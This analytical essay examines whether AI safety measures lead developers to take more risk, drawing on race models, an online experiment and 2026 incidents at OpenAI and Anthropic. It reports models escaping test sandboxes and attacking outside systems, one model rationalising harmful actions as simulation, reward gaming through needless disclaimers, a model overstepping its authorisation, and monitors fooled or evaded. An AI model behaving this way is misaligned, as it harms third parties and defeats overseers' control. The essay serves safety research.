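Secrecy matters as much as rivalry in these models. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, they both stop by a definite point, which in several cases is close to where a monopolist would stop. If news of a rival's decision arrives too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Safety work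 that lowers the risk would still lead the firms to stop later, but it would lead a monopolist to stop later too.

### A race with three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives figures we can use to calculate an offset. Three AI companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have. At the start, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. The assumed chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period is 75%.

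Li Gan considers a rule requiring every company to put 25% of its compute into safety. The risk falls to 53.6%. His equations give that figure if each company raises capability research from 50% to 75% of its compute, which is all that remains after safety. We calculate from the same equations that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%. The offset share is therefore about 0.26.

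The companies can't compensate any further because they have no compute left to move into research. This limit is odd because it also leaves them no compute for serving customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals, and a real company that needs this revenue would probably stop sooner.

In this model, extra safety spending is worth having even during a race, but a rule that made all three companies slow down would reduce the risk far more. With safety spending still at 5%, the best common pace for the companies would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 4.1%. The risk figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts.

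### An experiment with people in a race

All of these results depend on the modellers' assumptions about how firms behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made after the first round by 338 people in 172 pairs.

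In each round, both players chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. Each player earned 2 units if both chose unsafe and 1 if both chose safe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

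The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

After the first round, 56% of choices were unsafe in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would choose unsafe less often at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, 64% of choices were unsafe. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices in the race.

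We can turn these results into offset shares by treating the maximum risk as something a safety measure might lower. A winner who made the average proportion of unsafe choices would face a risk of about 51% in the 90% group and 33% in the 60% group. That is almost the same reduction we would expect if behaviour stayed the same, so the offset share is about 0. Between the 60% group and the 10% group, the risk falls from 33% to 6.4%. It would have fallen to 5.6% if behaviour had stayed the same, so the offset share is 0.03.

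| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Winner's risk at that average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 51% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 10% | 64% | 6% |

These people were competing directly and could see their own risk on the screen, yet they kept nearly all of the safety gain. This is evidence that rivalry alone doesn't produce a full offset. It also fits the prediction that safety improvements work best on competitors who pay little attention to safety.

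This evidence is limited, partly because a full offset was impossible in the second comparison. Even someone who always chose the unsafe option would face only a 10% risk. The 10% group also took part later than the others, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

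The players may also have had good strategic reasons to ignore the maximum risk. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose unsafe would tie and have 68 units each before any setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, each would keep 6.8 units on average. A player who always chose safe against an opponent who always chose unsafe would lose the race and end up with 5.4. Unsafe was therefore still slightly better against that opponent, although both players would have had 59 units if they had always chosen safe.

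The opponent's previous move predicted a player's choice better than the maximum risk did. In one of the main models, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. If this happens between AI companies, a safety technique that makes one company a little bolder could make its rivals bolder too, even if they never respond to the technique itself. The total offset would then be larger than a study of one company would suggest.

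But this finding came from an exploratory analysis, run after the researchers' original predictions had failed. In their planned analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was also less consistent. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen safe, and this association was significant in only one of the two fullest models. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

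The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much competition contributed. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. An AI company has far more to win, and other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. A company's board might compensate more than the participants did, because it would study a change in risk that people playing for small sums may ignore.

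### When safety research slows only careful developers

Some people concerned about AI made a different argument in 2026. Suppose safety researchers show that developers need additional safeguards that no law requires. Careful developers adopt the safeguards and spend time on tests and repairs, while reckless developers ignore them and move ahead. More capable systems attract more investment and help build the next generation, so the reckless developers' lead grows. The most dangerous developers end up controlling the technology as a result of the research.

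Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are equally likely to lead the field. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if the careful one leads and 10% if the reckless one does, so the overall chance is 6%. A new safeguard halves the careful developer's risk to 1%. If that developer's chance of leading stays at 50%, the overall risk falls to 5.5%. But if the safeguard slows the developer so much that its chance of leading drops to 20%, the overall risk rises to 8.2%. The whole benefit disappears once its chance of leading falls below about 44%.

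The risk in this example rose because a different developer came out ahead, which is a selection effect. It isn't risk compensation, because nobody took more risk as a result of feeling safer. The careful developer became more careful and the reckless one didn't change. Putting these figures into the formula for the offset share gives 5.4, which someone might wrongly take to mean that developers had reacted very strongly to the safeguard.

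Researchers should respond differently to compensation and selection. To limit compensation, they might avoid making a developer's most dangerous options look safer. To limit selection, they should make safeguards take so little time and money that a developer can use them without losing its lead, or get governments to require them of everyone. A technique that replaces six months of testing with one month would help the careful developer keep up. The argument therefore applies to research that creates new work for careful developers, but much less to research that reduces the time or money existing safeguards require.

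The argument's least certain premise is that being careful makes a developer slower overall. Testing takes time, and a careful developer may turn down profitable contracts. But customers may refuse to buy an unreliable product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Where that is true, a developer that skips safeguards doesn't gain much of a lead.

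Helping the careful developer isn't a reliable remedy either. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing one firm's compute can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants if the subsidy is so large that rivals can barely compete, because the firm can then concentrate on safety. But subsidizing a firm that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

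Some companies' safety policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines these provisions. The rationale for them is that the danger already exists, so one more similar model adds very little.

This makes some sense for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a crime can go to whichever company has the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards elsewhere may not stop him. It makes much less sense for accidents. Suppose two companies have a million users each, and weaker safeguards raise the number of users seriously harmed from 1 to 5 per million. If only the first company weakens its safeguards, 6 people are harmed. If the second follows, 10 are, so the second company has added 4 victims even though its safeguards are no weaker than its competitor's.

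A company also has to judge its competitor's model correctly, which GovAI considers very difficult. It may overestimate what the other model can do or miss some of that model's safeguards, and then weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily. If several companies have the same provision, one company's lapse can lead all the others to lower their standards at once. Standards might also slip gradually, with each company making a small change that looks harmless compared with the last one.

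These provisions apply when a rival is careless, not when safety improves, so they aren't risk compensation either. But they affect how much a new safety technique is worth. If only the most careful company adopts it, the provisions may later let that company drop it because a competitor's safeguards are weaker. A technique cheap enough that even the least careful company uses it would leave the others with less of an excuse to weaken their safeguards.

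## Whether safety concerns hold AI developers back

A 2024 commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* pointed out that developers can offset a safety gain only if safety concerns have been holding them back. If they already train the most capable systems they can afford and release them as soon as they work, the public keeps the whole benefit of the safety gain. The commenter thought developers might continue this way, at nearly full speed, until AI led to disaster or triumph.

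Trammell thought there was a good chance that developers would become more restrained, since the best systems in 2024 were not yet very capable or very dangerous. Neither of them discussed any particular company's decisions, but by late 2026 companies had published details of quite a few such decisions.

### RLHF as an early example

Trammell's example of risk compensation in AI is RLHF, but it is a doubtful one because it dates from years when he and the commenter saw little restraint among developers. Language models without RLHF often ignore requests or make up something offensive. Companies had reason not to release such models, largely because few people would have wanted to use them. Developers would probably have released the improved models even if they hadn't noticed the gain in safety, so most of RLHF's effect on releases may not have been risk compensation.

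Trammell's source on RLHF's effect on capabilities was a 2023 assessment by Paul Christiano. Christiano defended his work on RLHF and wasn't persuaded that it had done more harm than good. One of his arguments was that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with more abrupt change once they realized what it could do.

Training with rewards can also make a model look safer than it is. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example from February 2026, when Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and it was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic noticed this, but a developer that didn't might have mistaken the disclaimers for honesty.

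### OpenAI's pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing models for hacking skills when the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

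OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI used the pause to make its research systems harder to break out of and to monitor more of what the models did. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

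The large run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. A believer in risk compensation would expect a company to stop when it sees danger and go ahead once it has safeguards, as OpenAI did here. But OpenAI was already planning the run. If it would otherwise have done the run a little later with weaker protection, the safeguards made the run safer. They would have added risk only if OpenAI would otherwise have cancelled the run or postponed it for much longer. A company in a close race seems unlikely to give up its largest run, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI would have done.

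OpenAI had to stop training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company restarted training on 1 October. During the pause, it cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of isolated environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

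Outside reviewers had also found problems, including a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, had carried out a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but that the reviewers still hadn't verified the fixes in late October.

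Safety concerns were clearly what held back training during these pauses. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as much as the public, but that makes little difference here, because a company that stops for fear of lawsuits will also relax once it thinks an accident is less likely.

The two pauses lasted only 25 days in total, though. If better safety work had made both unnecessary and OpenAI had used every extra day for training, it would have trained for 365 days in the year instead of 340, or about 7% more. If risk rose in proportion, any safety measure that cut it by more than about 7% would still have lowered overall risk despite the extra training. This estimate leaves out the longer delay to the largest run and any project the company never started because it seemed too dangerous. Risk may also rise faster than the amount of training. Still, the published pauses suggest that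 OpenAI was training at close to full speed for most of the year.

OpenAI also kept releasing products during the second pause. Its list of releases includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The company advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price.

### Limits on what OpenAI released

OpenAI showed more restraint over who could use the most dangerous features. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but now considered the safeguards good enough. Most users would get a version that refuses advanced hacking work. A small group of testers would get the full abilities first, followed by people defending computer systems.

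OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. But Astra is also much better at hacking. If attackers try equally often and each successful request does more than 4.8 times as much harm as before, Astra is more dangerous. These figures leave out OpenAI's other layers of protection, and there is no good estimate of the harm per request, so we can't tell whether the risk rose or fell.

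CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a hacking model on 5 November to a few vetted customers. The other customers approved for that kind of work were due to get access within weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened an older hacking model to all the approved customers. OpenAI would hardly have offered such a tool without vetting, so in this case a safeguard led to a release.

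The release may not have increased total risk, because the same tool also helps defenders. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. It also helped them develop ways to exploit 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. Whether the world is safer depends on how quickly people install the fixes and whether anyone dishonest passes the vetting. This is the tradeoff between action risk and inaction risk that Shlegeris described, and nobody has good figures for either risk.

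In late September, OpenAI also scrapped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Safety was at least part of the reason, but OpenAI may also have had a commercial one, since an assistant that does things its owner never approved is a poor product.

Nearly two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work. The public went without GPT-6.1 for those two months and then got a better model. If the new model oversteps its instructions less often, the delay probably reduced risk. But people may also trust it with larger jobs, and no published figures let us compare the two effects.

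### Anthropic's pauses and its two versions of one model

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, both now at version 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's generally released models, such as Fable, come with classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block work such as writing malware. Mythos runs without these cyber safeguards, and only selected partners can use it.

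The classifiers very probably led Anthropic to release the model more widely. Without them, it would have had to either limit the model to a few partners or give everyone a hacking tool without safeguards. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had restricted Mythos, so the company was evidently willing to limit a release.

Invented figures can illustrate how this could affect the risk of misuse. Suppose the partners' version carries 1 unit of risk, and an unprotected release to everyone would carry 100, which the classifiers cut by 95% to 5. Releasing both versions then carries 6 units, which is far less than 100 but six times the risk of keeping the model with the partners. The extra risk may be worth taking because the public gets a very useful tool. But an observer who compared Fable only with an unprotected release would miss the increase.

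Anthropic also slowed parts of its research. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewarding models for cheating, and restored them only after fixing them. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, it paused external tests of hacking skills and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and secure its testing environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some tasks were still waiting for a person to check them.

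Some of this caution was less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it may seem. Repairing a broken training task makes a model more capable as well as safer, because a broken task teaches the model to cheat instead of doing the work. Moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy was a clearer sacrifice. Most work on new product features stopped while they were away, and they could return only when their teams had met strict conditions.

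Anthropic has also called for a way to slow the whole industry and let everyone verify the slowdown. Its leaders would apparently accept a slower pace if their competitors did too. If competition is already making a company go faster than it wants to, greater safety may not speed it up much. But greater safety could make the company less keen on an agreement to slow down, which is what worries Collman.

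### How safe the companies thought they were

OpenAI had tried to isolate the models that attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software Artifactory. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and didn't cover every test in which models used tools. It later estimated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also admitted that some early signs could have prompted a quicker response.

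This looks rather like risk compensation. Because OpenAI trusted the isolated environment, it let models run there with less protection than its customers' versions had. It had a good reason, since nobody can measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But without some form of isolation, the company probably wouldn't have run such a test. It took a risk it didn't know about, as a developer might in Collman's argument.

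Anthropic made a simpler mistake. An outside partner's tests were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic first suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation.

In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should have been more careful about believing what the models said. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model often acknowledged that it might do real harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company hadn't found signs of behaviour this serious in its checks before release, and it had missed a fourth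 break-in, from January, in its first search of about 141,000 records.

In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. By the break-even formula, people would have to give the newer models about 2.7 times as many such tasks to cancel the improvement. But Anthropic isn't sure how far these results apply outside a simulation.

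Monitoring can also give false comfort. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but some of its monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and they reached the same conclusion.

Both companies became more careful once they knew what had happened, which they could do only because the damage was limited.

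### Developers and Hedlund's conditions

The conditions that Hedlund proposed for drivers apply quite well to AI developers.

| Condition for compensation | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| They notice the measure | Yes, because they install most safeguards themselves and test them |
| It affects them | Usually, because it changes what they can release and how much computing power they need |
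| They have a reason to take more risk | Yes, because more capable models attract customers and investors |
| They are free to take more risk | Mostly, because they write many of their own safety rules |

OpenAI has more or less acknowledged that safeguards make it more willing to proceed. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safety measures. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that account, the company now asks for stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout training. The report says OpenAI expects this to slow releases but also to give it more confidence in moving forward safely. That confidence may be justified, but risk compensation would also begin with greater confidence.

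Developers also have a strong incentive to take risks. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares on the stock market. But a serious accident at such a time could be extremely expensive.

Developers face some outside limits, such as the Pentagon's ban on Mythos. But OpenAI delayed Astra in August under its own policy, and it told the White House voluntarily.

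If a safeguard removes nearly all the danger from a system, developers may take more risks without cancelling much of the benefit, as users of the HIV-prevention drug PrEP did.

### Research that reveals danger

Some safety research finds dangers without removing them, which should make developers more careful. For example, OpenAI tested the Astra model's hacking ability over a few days in early August, decided one night that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and announced tighter limits the next day.

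In practice the same research often both exposes weaknesses to fix and reassures the developer. In September, OpenAI used agents to test its defences, and they found several ways out. The company closed these and then resumed training. It was also reassured that the agents hadn't found an easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it.

An audit that finds nothing can make a developer less careful, which is dangerous if the developer overrates the audit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has a serious hidden fault, and the developer will release it only if it believes the chance is below 5%. The audit catches 60% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is still about 9% (0.08/0.88), so the developer should wait. But if the developer thinks the audit catches 95% of faults, it will put the chance at about 1%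 and release the system.

This developer would have released nothing without an audit, but because it trusts the audit too much, it releases a faulty system in 8% of cases. For a developer that would have released the system anyway, the same audit lowers the chance of releasing a faulty system from 20% to 8%, provided the developer stops when the audit finds something. Anthropic's experience with its own pre-release checks suggests that this kind of mistake is a real possibility.

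Researchers who test AI systems should publish how often their tests miss known faults. They can measure this by deliberately planting faults in a model and counting how many the auditors find. Anthropic did part of this when it trained a model on 80 tasks that reward cheating. The resulting model tried, in simulations, to break out of its environment and attack other systems. Giving such a model to auditors who don't know its history would test how reliable their approval is.

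### How to measure an offset in AI

Developers already have some of the tools to estimate the three risks that go into an offset share. They can run an old and a new model on the same tasks, with and without the safeguard, and count the harmful actions, weighting them by severity. They can then estimate total harm by multiplying the weighted count per task by the number of tasks people give the model in real use.

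To test whether safeguards lead a company to take more risks, it is better to compare features within that company than to compare the periods before and after a safeguard arrives. Companies add safeguards when their models become more dangerous, so safeguards and danger rise together anyway. If safeguards do encourage risk-taking, a new safeguard against hacking should lead the company to offer hacking features more freely, but shouldn't change its policy on biology. If access to both grows equally fast, competition or ordinary demand is probably responsible.

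For example, suppose people gave a model 10 million hacking-related tasks per month before the safeguard and 13 million per month a year later, while use of the biology features, which had no new safeguard, grew by 10%. The best guess is then that hacking-related use would have reached 11 million without the safeguard. Suppose the company has also given the model more freedom to act on its own, which makes each task somewhat riskier.

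| Situation after a year | Tasks per month | Harm per million tasks | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 11 million | 4 | 44 |
| Safeguard, no change in plans | 11 million | 2 | 22 |
| What the company did | 13 million | 2.5 | 32.5 |

The offset share is 10.5/22, or about 0.48. A researcher who assumed that use would otherwise have stayed at 10 million would get 0.63, because they would count growth that was coming anyway as an effect of the safeguard.

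Researchers could learn what a company would have done by asking it directly, before anyone knows whether the safeguard works. The people who decide on releases could write down what they would do if it succeeded, what they would do if it failed, and how risky they think each option is. Researchers could later compare these plans with what happened. They could also show the same people descriptions of invented systems, with a safeguard added to some at random, though people may be more cautious on paper than when a competitor has just released something.

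The study would have to run for at least a year or two. In 2026, training restarted within days of new safeguards, but OpenAI took about two months to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, and the effect on a company's next generation of models could take much longer to appear.

Researchers would also need access to the companies' private plans. That became more realistic on 16 November, when OpenAI announced that it was letting outside groups work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine how well its models behave and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. Such groups could collect the forecasts if the companies agreed. With only a few leading developers, researchers would have to compare many release decisions within each one. Those decisions influence one another, and the estimate would have a wide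 margin of error.

Counting harmful actions would also miss dangers that haven't yet caused harm. If a safeguard prevents frequent small failures, companies may give their models much more power while the count keeps falling, just as a town may grow behind a levee during dry years. The assessors would therefore need to record separately what each model can do, how many people use it, and how much it can do without a person's approval.
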